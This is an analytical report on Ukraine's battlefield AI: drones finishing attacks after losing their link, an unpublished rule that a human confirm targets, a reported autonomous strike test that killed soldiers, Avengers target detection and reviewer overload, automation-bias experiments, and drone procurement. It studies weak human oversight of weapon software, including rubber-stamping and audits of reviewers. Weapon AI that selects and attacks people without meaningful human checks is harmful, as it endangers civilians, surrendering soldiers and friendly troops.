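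Even when a pilot chooses a target carefully, terminal guidance removes a protection, because the drone continues its attack after losing its link and nobody can call it off. For example, a pilot might lock onto a military truck and lose the link when the drone is 500 metres away. At 25 metres a second, the drone would take another 20 seconds to reach the truck.

In 20 seconds a person on foot covers about 30 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 280. A family could pull up beside the truck, or its driver could climb out with his hands raised. The pilot, who has also lost the video, would not know. Someone watching through a second drone, as at Borysivka, might see this but could not stop the strike. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive,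 but the crew cannot do so after the link fails.

The software may also switch to the wrong object. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. A pilot with a working link to the drone might have corrected its course.

Even with radio control, a pilot could not always stop a strike. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, so at 25 metres a second the pilot cannot intervene in the last 50 to 75 metres. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, so the drone in the example is no worse than a shell on this point, and a human has at least looked at the target shortly before impact. But the drone lacks a safeguard of the piloted FPV, which usually crashes or misses when its link fails.

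While the link lasts, the pilot can still intervene. NORDA's test pilot twice took back control just before the drone would have hit the car. Jamming removes this ability to abort just when crews most need terminal guidance. Longer lock-on ranges can also increase the time a drone flies without a pilot. NORDA's early modules could lock on from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. At 25 metres a second, the longest possible flight without a pilot grew from 16 seconds to 80.

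Unless an order required pilots to keep the ability to abort a strike, this safeguard was never a rule, so nobody had to repeal anything to remove it.

### What human control costs under jamming

Ukraine clearly lost hits by steering drones by radio until impact and by keeping the power to abort, because both need the link that a jammer cuts. The second premise is therefore right about both. Commanders could keep the power to abort by forbidding pilots to lock on wherever they expect to lose the link, but they would give up many of the strikes they bought the software for.

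*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Pilots control these drones through a cable, which limits their range but lets pilots abort a strike despite jamming. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that cables had proved far more effective than AI targeting. The National Guard presumably chose the drones because they hit their targets, so the figure is poor evidence of caution. But it shows that an army under heavy jamming can keep the power to abort without giving up effective weapons.

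Having a pilot choose the target was much less of a handicap than having one steer. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers cover roughly 200 to 300 metres around whatever they protect. A pilot can often lock on from farther away, in seconds, while the picture is still good. But the strike can fail if the target is out of radio range, or if Russia jams the front line itself and the link fails soon after launch. A Ukrainian manufacturer described such jamming in 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In those conditions, the drone needs a cable, a relay or software that picks the target.

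Human classification probably made the strikes more effective, since software still cannot tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one. Two pilots quoted by Kirichenko want a person to make that judgement. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remote-controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but it has not enabled automatic firing for fear of hitting Ukrainian troops. A company representative told the BBC "We can enable it" once experience and feedback from ground forces show when it is safe. This reason for keeping a human in charge of firing will weaken as the software improves.

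## The rule that a human must confirm the target

DevDroid decided on its own not to enable automatic firing, but officials describe human confirmation as a principle for all of Ukraine's forces. They do not appear to have published a text of the rule, and accounts of what it requires conflict.

### What the rule requires

The reporter Lucile Brizard wrote in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) that the defence ministry currently bans full autonomy and that a person must check targets in the final stages of interception. She also wrote that Ukraine had "no official policy or framework" for deploying autonomous weapons. The researcher Gerald Mako wrote the same month, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of interception.

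Mako's version can't be literally right, because it would outlaw terminal guidance, which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine openly promotes. The ministry's *AI-driven army* lists, among the current uses of AI, software that locks on to a target and strikes it despite jamming. Mako and Brizard were both responding to one New Scientist article and used almost the same words, so they may be paraphrasing the same sentence. If so, they count as one source for the ban.

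Brizard's two statements are easier to reconcile, because a ministry can forbid something in an internal order without having a public policy on it. Such an order would be hard to enforce, since Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. There may also be no order, and journalists may be calling a widely shared practice a rule.

Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher and former government adviser, described the rule as a practice in early 2025. She said in Nover's interview, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that the armed forces shared a "common vision" that humans must stay in control, but that no strategy, law or regulation required it. The only document she knew of was a white paper from the digital ministry, which had no legal force. By her account, the ministry promised in it both to comply with international law and not to limit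 military AI.

If Bondar was right in 2025 and Brizard in 2026, the ministry introduced the ban in between. A safeguard would have grown stronger during the war, contrary to the claim that a threat to survival erodes caution. But without the ban's text or date, outsiders can't tell whether the ministry introduced a new rule or began describing an existing practice as a ban. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, should know of any ban. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), he called human in the loop "the most effective approach" and the one Ukraine was currently pursuing. That sounds more like a choice the ministry could revise than a ban.

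A weak version of the rule would require a person to choose the target before software takes over. A stronger version, the one Bondar described to Nover, would require that a person be able to stop the strike until impact. Terminal guidance meets only the weak version when jamming cuts the link, because the operator can no longer stop the strike. So if crews generally follow a rule, it must be the weak version.

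It is also unclear whether the rule covers air defence, where automation has gone furthest and "interception" usually means shooting down a drone or missile. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a system that automates 95 per cent of the process of intercepting Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. An editor's note in LB.ua, which credits the figure to Fedorov, says the system automates 95 per cent of interceptions. Under Zavadska's description, a person might still confirm every target as part of the remaining 5 per cent, whereas LB.ua's wording could mean that most interceptions need no confirmation.

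The Octopus interceptor is designed to work without approval for each interception, so it would breach a rule that required a human to verify every target. Officials may not apply the rule to targets without people on board. A mistake is also less likely to kill someone when the target is a Shahed, although software could still confuse a Shahed with a friendly aircraft.

### The reported test near Bakhmut

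On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a claim that Ukrainian drones had killed soldiers with no human choosing the targets. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer who owns a Ukrainian drone company. This reportedly happened in a test around mid-2024. Brizard places the test near Bakhmut and Mako places it near Chasiv Yar, a town just to the west, so the two accounts are compatible.

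According to these accounts, Ukrainian forces programmed ten quadcopters before launch and sent them towards Russian positions in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of a drone in this mode. The drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked what they found. They sent back no video, and nobody could call them off.

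Human pilots later flew other drones over the area to inspect the result. Kokhanovskyy said they found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the toll as two Russian soldiers killed and says the manufacturer "confirmed" it. But this is the manufacturer's claim about its own drones, and nobody has independently confirmed it.

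Everything publicly known about the test comes from Kokhanovskyy. Brizard called his statements the only evidence that weapons of this kind had killed soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to present his drones as the first of their kind. But he was describing an attack that his government's reported rules would forbid, which makes it somewhat less likely that he invented the story outright.

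Even if the inspection happened as he described, it can't show how the soldiers died. Nobody watched the drones choose or strike a target, and the pilots who came later saw only the aftermath. On a heavily contested part of the front, artillery or another drone crew could have hit the same truck. The pilots also couldn't tell from the aftermath whether a soldier had been trying to surrender. Mako argues more generally that autonomous weapons may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators would have little to examine if an attack appeared to break the law.

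The claim can be reconciled with two other accounts, since both leave room for one unusual test in 2024. Bondar told Nover that engineers could already build a drone that found a target and decided to strike it, by combining a chip for recognising targets with another for flying the drone. She said the armed forces did not allow such drones to operate on their own because they made too many mistakes. "Walrus", a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that both sides could carry out autonomous strikes but did not do so widely.

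An order to attack everything in an area also avoids the hardest technical problem, which is working out whose side a person or vehicle is on. The drone only has to detect them. The simplest autonomous weapon to build therefore gives no protection to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers, all of whom the law of war forbids attacking.

Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, but that doesn't rule out similar attacks by other companies or units. If commanders refused further tests although the drones worked well, they showed restraint. But they may have lost interest in a poor weapon if most of the ten drones hit nothing, which is consistent with a result of two soldiers and a truck.

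In 2025, Bondar knew of no formal Ukrainian rule that a human must confirm the target, so the 2024 test probably broke with common practice rather than a written order. If so, the test is better evidence that a safeguard was missing than that one eroded.

### What officials said in 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025, senior Ukrainians have become more open about wanting autonomous weapons. None has publicly called for an end to human confirmation, but some of their statements leave room for exceptions.

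Kyrylo Budanov changed his tone the most. In late August 2025, as head of military intelligence, he said he saw no "serious progress" on AI in weapons beyond individual functions such as target correction, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence chief explains AI use and future of 'combat robots'*. On 23 April 2026, by then head of the president's office, he told the Kyiv Security Forum that building more drones no longer solved the problem and that Ukraine needed to move to autonomous systems that could identify targets independently, according to Mazurenko (2026), *Head of Zelenskyy's Office reveals Ukraine is preparing technological "presents" for Russians*. He said such systems already existed and would soon surprise the enemy, but Euromaidan Press (2026) noted that he gave no details. In May he spoke more cautiously of prototypes, according to RBC-Ukraine.

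Budanov's words don't necessarily conflict with the rule, since software can identify a target and still wait for a person to approve the attack. He may also have been addressing Moscow. He discussed peace negotiations at the same forum, according to the Office of the President of Ukraine's *Kyrylo Budanov Discussed Negotiations, Drone Technologies, and the Impact of Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), and the promise of a secret weapon could strengthen Ukraine's bargaining position.

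Zelensky has mostly spoken of autonomy as a danger. On 24 September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that drones would soon attack infrastructure and people "fully autonomously", and that the world was moving too slowly to defend itself (Khomenko, 2025, *Zelenskyy Warns World*). In October 2026 he warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions within a year. Both statements were forecasts, and a leader can warn about a weapon while his own army develops it.

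Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until 2024, predicted that Ukraine would have to win the race for autonomous weapons no later than 2027, according to Euromaidan Press. His deadline is evidence of pressure on the rule, but not of official plans to change it, because he no longer commands the forces.

Fedorov promoted automation throughout his six months as defence minister. In September 2026, after his dismissal, he said that drones carried out more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Such an army could still have human operators, as the assault near Lyptsi did in December 2024. CSIS describes that assault as Ukraine's first fully unmanned operation, but people remotely controlled its ground robots and FPV drones.

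Tsvok has spoken in the most detail about the limits of autonomy. In April 2026, a month after the AI centre opened, he told the news agency AP that AI was a matter of Ukraine's survival, but that the goal was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". By mid-June he was telling Reuters that AI systems could eventually become so fast that human involvement would slow decisions down. He asked how people would keep up with the decisions they proposed, as Hunder reported in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*.

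On 24 June, LB.ua published Tsvok's description of a case in which a weapon could fire without human approval. If soldiers know which direction the enemy is coming from, have a gun turret that can recognise any object, and are absolutely certain that no friendly forces are in the area, he said, the turret "can operate autonomously". If civilians might be present, the question would be how to manage the risk. He added that Ukraine had to be extremely careful about allowing full autonomy.

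Tsvok's turret was hypothetical, so the interview does not show that Ukraine uses one this way. The ministry's summary of the interview omitted the scenario and his remarks about keeping a human in the loop. *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*, a Euromaidan Press article about that summary, reported that turrets fire under an operator's remote control. It also repeated Tsvok's assurance that Ukraine was not building fully autonomous weapons and that a human kept the final say. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the turret he described unless he uses "fully autonomous" to mean something narrower than a weapon that fires without approval.

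By early December 2026 the government had not publicly repealed or relaxed the rule. Radio Svoboda headlined an October report on AI at the front "Found – struck. Already without an operator", but the headline could equally describe terminal guidance after a pilot has chosen the target. Officials may find it easier to allow exceptions one by one than to announce that the rule has changed. CSIS had already found that human confirmation might give way to "higher-level supervision", in which people would still control the system but might no longer approve each strike.

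### Why the rule has lasted

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told Brizard that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". If the threat alone determined Ukraine's choices, it would have abandoned human confirmation as soon as its engineers could build a drone that worked without it. Several other considerations could have kept the rule in place.

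One reason for the rule is international law, although no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. Mako argues that these duties require human judgement, and that responsibility becomes unclear when software chooses the target. The engineer, manufacturer, commander and state could blame one another.

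But the law doesn't clearly require a person to approve every target. The duty to distinguish military targets from civilians might allow a commander to send an autonomous drone against tanks in an empty field, and better target recognition would make such attacks easier to justify. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder to automate, because the value of destroying a truck depends on the wider battle. So the law could explain a ban on autonomous attacks near civilians better than it could explain a ban on all autonomous attacks.

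Allies give Ukraine a more practical reason for caution. Britain's defence ministry helps fund Tsvok's AI centre, and Tsvok told AP that such relationships mattered militarily and politically. Mako warns that allies with different standards could find it difficult to fight together. Yet American policy does not require a person to confirm each target either. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, which leaves room for a person to approve an area or a mission instead. None of these accounts shows an ally making its support conditional on Ukraine's rule. If Ukraine kept the rule mainly to reassure allies, it would have good reason to publish it.

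Some Ukrainians also have moral objections. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, were uneasy about autonomous weapons. But their unease was strongest where mistakes could lead to friendly fire, so it is hard to tell moral concern from self-protection. Bondar told Nover that ethics was not Ukraine's first priority because it needed something "very efficient that can kill Russians", and called this "almost an official position". As a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, she had little reason to make it look indifferent to ethics, so her account deserves some weight. It doesn't cover the moral views of individual pilots, who may refuse a strike whatever the ministry's priorities are.

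The best-supported explanation for the rule is that the software makes too many mistakes. Bondar said that people in every branch of the military she had spoken to did not yet trust it. In one case, software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Bondar said Ukraine kept a human in charge "more from a safety standpoint rather than an ethical one".

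She did not say when or where the mistake happened, how good the software was or how often it made similar errors. Still, this single case shows how the rule could protect Ukrainian soldiers. It is also consistent with DevDroid's fear of hitting Ukrainian troops and Tsvok's condition that none be near the turret.

A November 2026 test by the American company Vals AI found another kind of error, with leading AI systems marking civilians, medical staff and ambulances as targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). In one comparison, 14 systems looked for targets in an AI-generated image. Ukrainian drones don't carry these systems, so the test is weak evidence of error rates at the front. But it does suggest that general progress in AI won't automatically stop software from marking legally protected people as targets.

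The danger of friendly fire depends on both where a drone searches for targets and how accurately its software identifies them. Suppose the software identifies 95 per cent of soldiers on each side correctly and attacks everyone it labels Russian. Among 100 Russian and 100 Ukrainian soldiers, it would attack 95 Russians and five Ukrainians. Behind Russian lines, it would attack no Ukrainian soldiers if none were present. Choosing the area carefully could therefore protect Ukraine's own troops even if the software were poor at recognition, but it would not protect civilians still living there.

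A wish to avoid friendly fire may explain where exceptions to human confirmation appear. Kokhanovskyy's drones reportedly flew towards Russian positions, and Tsvok's turret would fire only where there were no friendly forces. Interceptors are weaker evidence for this, because their targets are unmanned, which also removes most of the legal and moral objections. But a wish to avoid friendly fire could allow an order to kill everyone in an area, which legal or moral concern could not easily explain.

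If unreliable recognition is the main reason for the rule, the rule should end once software makes no more mistakes than pilots do, or few enough for commanders to accept. It would probably end first in areas without Ukrainian troops, and later where the two sides are close. Better accuracy would not weaken a moral objection to machines choosing whom to kill, and it would make legal requirements only partly easier to meet. Allied pressure would last as long as allies cared about the rule.

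Recognition errors also make the rule a poor test of whether a threat to survival erodes caution, because a threatened state would keep human confirmation out of self-interest as long as it prevents friendly fire. A commander will face the difficult choice when software can tell Russians from Ukrainians better than a tired pilot does, and stopping to confirm a target means missing it.

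## Human confirmation when targets are many and time is short

The rule that a person must confirm each target is most likely to become a formality when software proposes targets faster than people can check them. The usual example in Ukraine is Avengers, the software that searches Delta's video for Russian equipment.

### What Avengers does and what people still decide

James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with an American assistance group for Ukraine, described the process in an article for the Modern War Institute. An operator has about 30 live drone feeds on one screen. When Avengers finds a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside the feed. The operator looks at the video, decides what the object is and publishes it on Delta's map with its position, the time, an image and the operator's user name. Andreasen wants the US Army to buy Delta, which gives him a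 reason to describe it favourably, but he did see parts of the system in use.

Operators label an object only as precisely as the evidence allows, for example as a howitzer or just a car, and mark it as friendly, enemy or unknown. After they publish it, someone with authority over the area must still decide whether the target is worth a weapon and whether an attack would endanger civilians or Ukrainian troops. Ukraine gives much of this authority to local commanders, who may delegate it before a target appears. If an FPV crew gets the task, its pilot normally sees the target too.

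A wrong detection may therefore have to get past three people, but that helps only if each of them checks it independently. If the operator, the commander and the pilot each catch 80 per cent of the errors that reach them, eight of every 1,000 wrong detections end in a strike. If the commander and the pilot trust the operator's label, the number rises to 200.

The defence ministry also promotes a use of Avengers data that may involve no such review. Its August 2026 announcement, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, describes drones that enter an assigned area, detect a target by themselves and "act in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not say whether that means striking the target or reporting it.

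### How long a reviewer has

The claim that Avengers identifies 12,000 targets a week comes from the ministry's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, which Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* (2024) reported on 23 September 2024. The number covers vehicles and equipment. It works out at about 1.2 a minute, day and night. The time available for each depends on how many review posts the army staffs around the clock:

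| Review posts | Detections spread evenly | Half of a day's detections arrive within four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 8 minutes 24 seconds | 2 minutes 48 seconds |
| 100 | 84 minutes | 28 minutes |

Each post needs at least three people working eight-hour shifts, and more if they get days off.

The ministry has not published how many people review detections, how it divides the work among them, how long a careful review takes or what other duties the reviewers have. Delta had more than 200,000 registered users when Denys Shmyhal was defence minister, according to the ministry's *DELTA reaches over 200,000 registered users, Minister Shmyhal reports*. If one per cent of them reviewed detections, each would see an average of six a week. But detections cluster where the fighting is heaviest, so an operator there could still be overwhelmed while others had little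 to do.

Small differences in staffing can determine whether reviewers actually check each detection. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a general paper on human review of AI output, argues that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. If a careful look takes a minute, reviewers at one post staffed around the clock can check 1,440 detections a day. About 1,714 arrive, so the backlog grows by 274 a day until the reviewers start skipping or skimming. With a second post, they could check each day's detections with hours to spare.

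The 2024 figure is also out of date. By August 2026 Avengers was processing more than 100,000 video streams a month, twice the number the ministry gave in late 2025. Soldiers logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, or about 46,000 a week, according to the ministry's *DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day*. That is almost four times the weekly detections of 2024, though the strikes include attacks on people and on drones in flight. Either Avengers now finds far more, or most strikes begin with something a person spotted. The detection count also includes duplicates, which Shmyhal reported had fallen by 30 per cent, without saying how many remained.

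DroneXL (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the system has audited the ministry's figures. It is also unclear what the 70 per cent detection rate measures. In October 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* described the same number as "70% accuracy for unique units". If Avengers finds 70 per cent of the equipment in view, as the ministry now says, 12,000 detections a week would leave about 5,100 vehicles unnoticed. If accuracy instead means the share of detections that are correct, reviewers would have to catch 3,600 false alarms a week.

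### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, can lead an operator to accept a wrong suggestion, such as a box around a burnt-out truck, or to overlook a real vehicle because no alert appeared. An operator who watches 30 feeds mainly for alerts is likely to miss many of the targets that Avengers fails to detect.

The most relevant experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 West Point cadets, who are training to be US Army officers, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public sample came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from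 an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives estimates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment was not designed to show that.

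Both groups also kept their own answer in about 45 per cent of trials even though the AI's advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as distrust of algorithms, but judging by the number of trials, they seem to have counted cases where the AI agreed with the participant, who then had nothing to change.

The cadets in the experiment had to commit to a judgment before they saw the advice. Avengers operators lack that protection because they see the alert first. The cadets were also safe, and the design could not measure what people overlook when software flags nothing.

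People defer much more when they have no way to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) briefly showed 135 people images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then asked them to recall which symbol had gone with one of the images. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8, little better than guessing. Identifying a tank in clear view on a road resembles the cadets' task, but identifying a few warm pixels under a tree is closer to Holbrook's.

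Expertise makes people less likely to defer to a machine's mistakes, though perhaps not by enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 among the most experienced. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers more reassuring evidence. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not, and all four had experts doing tasks from their own work. Ukrainian operators know their task and have strong reasons to get it right, so results from bored volunteers probably exaggerate how often the operators defer to AI.

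Lack of time has the opposite effect. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 people two, five or ten seconds to compare pairs of faces. The participants relied more on automated advice when they were rushed. The effect of tiredness is less clear. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, an experiment on spotting undersea threats, tired participants used the automatic cues no differently but became more confident in their false alarms.

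Better software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If Avengers were wrong in 100 of 1,000 detections and reviewers caught 80 of the errors, 20 would get through. If an upgrade cut the errors to 20 but reviewers grew trusting and caught only four, 16 would get through. Fewer errors would reach the map, but reviewers would catch only 20% of the software's errors, down from 80%. A commander who looked only at the total would see an improvement, but would have little protection if Russia found a decoy that fooled the new software.

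### Hoskins's objection

Hoskins, the Edinburgh professor, thinks the problem is more fundamental than tired or hurried reviewers. He told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to AI's speed and authority. He argued that everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the software and is right, but that it changes nothing when an operator disagrees and turns out to be right.

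The last step is mistaken if taken literally, because an operator who recognises a Ukrainian vehicle and rejects the alert may save its crew. But Hoskins has a point about incentives. An operator who rejects an alert for a real howitzer can expect blame if it goes on to shell Ukrainian troops, but may get little credit for preventing a mistaken strike, because a strike that never happened is easy to forget.

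But "almost always" is too strong. The cadets seldom gave up a right answer because of wrong advice. Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often steer the final attack by hand because they score more hits that way than with tracking software. These pilots don't defer to software just because it is available, though choosing how to steer is easier than questioning hundreds of alerts.

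The best-known wartime example of rubber-stamping comes from Gaza, and it is disputed. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report in the Israeli magazine +972 that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the crucial human decision was setting that level, long before anyone reviewed a name.

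Militaries can measure whether operators defer to the software. The Cipher Brief proposes regularly auditing how often people overrule it, and treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. But approval rates alone can mislead, because if 98 per cent of alerts are correct, a perfect reviewer and one who approves everything differ on only two alerts in a hundred. Time per decision can mislead too. Three seconds may be enough for a tank in an open field, but reviewers who also spend three seconds on a blurred shape in a wood are probably not examining it.

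Planting known errors would be a better test. *The extended hollowed mind*, a paper about AI and learning, suggests counting how often people correct deliberately flawed suggestions. An army could put 100 pictures of wrecks, decoys and its own vehicles into the queue, with a safeguard to stop anyone from attacking them. Reviewers who were really checking the pictures would reject closer to 90 of them than ten.

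*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals and making reviewers give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. It also recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the software's. Applying this fully to Avengers would require operators to watch all the video themselves, which would defeat the software's purpose. In a quicker version, the software would mark a place in the picture but hide its classification until the operator had named the object.

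Delta stores the image, time and user name for each published object, which is part of what an auditor would need. Calculating a rejection rate would also require a record of the alerts that operators dismissed, and Andreasen doesn't mention one. Ukraine has not published rejection rates, review times or audit results for Avengers. Hoskins may be right about some overloaded posts, but outsiders cannot tell whether the same is true of the system as a whole.

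### Interceptors that need no approval

Confirming every target makes least sense in air defence. By May 2026 interceptor drones accounted for nearly 30 per cent of Ukraine's aerial kills, according to UNITED24 Media. The Octopus interceptor is designed to work without approval for each interception, but The Cipher Brief doesn't show how crews use it in practice. In late 2025 Deputy Defence Minister Yuriy Myronenko told the BBC that systems able to find and destroy targets entirely on their own did not exist yet, but that Ukraine had "partly implemented" the idea in some devices.

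Failing to attack a Shahed is usually more dangerous than attacking one by mistake, because nobody is aboard and the drone may kill people in the building it hits. In a ground attack near civilians, a mistaken attack is usually more dangerous than holding fire.

In a saturation attack, the attacker sends more drones at once than the defenders can handle. Suppose 60 reach a city within ten minutes and two operators need 40 seconds each to check and approve a target. They can approve 30, and the other 30 fly on unless the operators start approving targets without checking them. The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on approval in such an attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues more generally that having a human in the loop sometimes produces worse results than having none.

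This reasoning holds only if the need for approval limits the defence. If the city has just 20 interceptors ready, the two operators can check every target they can attack, and removing the operators would not save any lives. An interceptor also takes time to reach its target, so a person could often approve the attack while the interceptor is in flight.

Octopus fits the prediction that a threatened state drops its most burdensome safeguards first, but it doesn't show that the threat is the cause. Human approval is more burdensome in air defence, and the moral and legal reasons for requiring it are also weaker there. American policy also permits supervised weapons of this kind, though the United States faces no comparable danger.

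The most serious remaining risk is to friendly aircraft. In August 2026 Janes identified, in a government video, a Ukrainian Mi-8 helicopter carrying at least three interceptor drones. A helicopter hunting Shaheds flies in the same airspace at a broadly similar speed, so software that relied on speed alone could confuse the two. Human supervision may not prevent such a mistake. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to errors in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

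If nobody approves individual interceptions, measures to protect aircrews have to be in place beforehand. Commanders can close parts of the sky to interceptors while helicopters are flying, or fit crewed aircraft with transmitters whose signal the software recognises. The first measure fails if someone forgets to update the closed zone, and the second fails if the signal doesn't get through.

Falling debris endangers people whether or not a person approves the interception. A Shahed that is shot down over a city still falls, perhaps with its warhead intact, and so does an interceptor that misses. An operator or a preset rule could delay the interception until the drone is over open fields, but waiting might mean missing the last chance to stop it.

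## How Ukraine buys and tests drones in wartime

Testing a drone before use matters more when the drone finishes its attack without a pilot, or when a hurried reviewer approves whatever the software proposes. Ukraine relaxed this safeguard the most openly, by published decree. According to Bondar, official approval of a new weapon took more than two years before the 2022 invasion, and a 2023 programme aimed to cut that to about 45 days.

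### From maker to unit

A drone goes through five stages before a soldier can use it. First, the maker tests a prototype. The defence ministry then codifies the product, which means evaluating it and admitting it to military supply. Next, a state buyer signs a contract. Once the maker has built the drones, they go through acceptance, a check against the contract. Finally, they go to the unit.

Since the invasion, the government has changed these stages by amending its wartime procurement rules, mainly Resolution 1275 of 11 November 2022. In March 2023 it began buying drones under a pilot project that had to be renewed every year, which made it hard for makers to plan, according to the ministry's *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement*. In December 2024 the cabinet replaced the pilot with a lasting procedure. It also adopted Resolution 1450, which revised the codification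 of Ukrainian-made tactical drones (those that units fly near the front), according to the ministry's *For the attention of manufacturers of weapons and military equipment*. Commanders could now buy these drones without complicated approvals, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv to simplify procurement of drones electronic warfare equipment*. The new procedure applies only under martial law, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine regulates drone and electronic warfare equipment purchases during martial law*, so Ukraine will have to decide what to keep after the war.

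Later decrees changed the checks themselves. In June 2025 the cabinet let state buyers accept tactical drones without sending a representative, as long as the maker certified the quality of each one, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Government eases procurement rules for domestic drones, EW systems*. Amendments of 2 March 2026 went further. A law firm's summary, sk.ua's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, and the ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* both describe them.

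| Stage | Before the change | Tactical drones now | Changed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The state had to confirm a requirement before codification | A maker can apply without one | March 2026 |
| Technical specification | The state customer approved it | The maker approves it and registers it | March 2026 |
| Quality control | Standard state procedures applied | The maker's certificate is enough | March 2026 |
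| Acceptance | A state representative took part | The buyer may rely on the maker's certificate | June 2025 |

Few figures have been published on how long each stage takes. Bondar's figures cover approval as a whole, and 45 days was a target, not a measured average. The ministry said the 2026 changes would shorten the time needed to get a contract but did not say by how many days. More data is available on delivery. In late 2025, FPVs that units ordered through the state's online marketplace took an average of seven days to arrive, according to the ministry's *First 100 000 FPV drones delivered to Ukrainian military*. In the first half of 2026, the average for items in stock was nine days. Neither figure includes the time a maker needs to get a new model into the catalogue.

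*Ukrainian "Sokils," "Hydras" and "Kruks"* (2026) reported that the ministry had codified 413 types of uncrewed aircraft since the start of the year, over 30 per cent more than in the same period of 2025 and over 73 per cent more than in 2024. The total grew by roughly a third each year, so these figures show no distinct effect from the March 2026 reform. The rise may also be due as much to the growing number of makers as to easier rules.

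### Who pays and who chooses

Most drones reach the army through the Defence Procurement Agency, a state enterprise that contracts with manufacturers for the Defence Ministry. FPVs made up the largest share of the drones it contracted for in early 2026, according to the ministry's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026).

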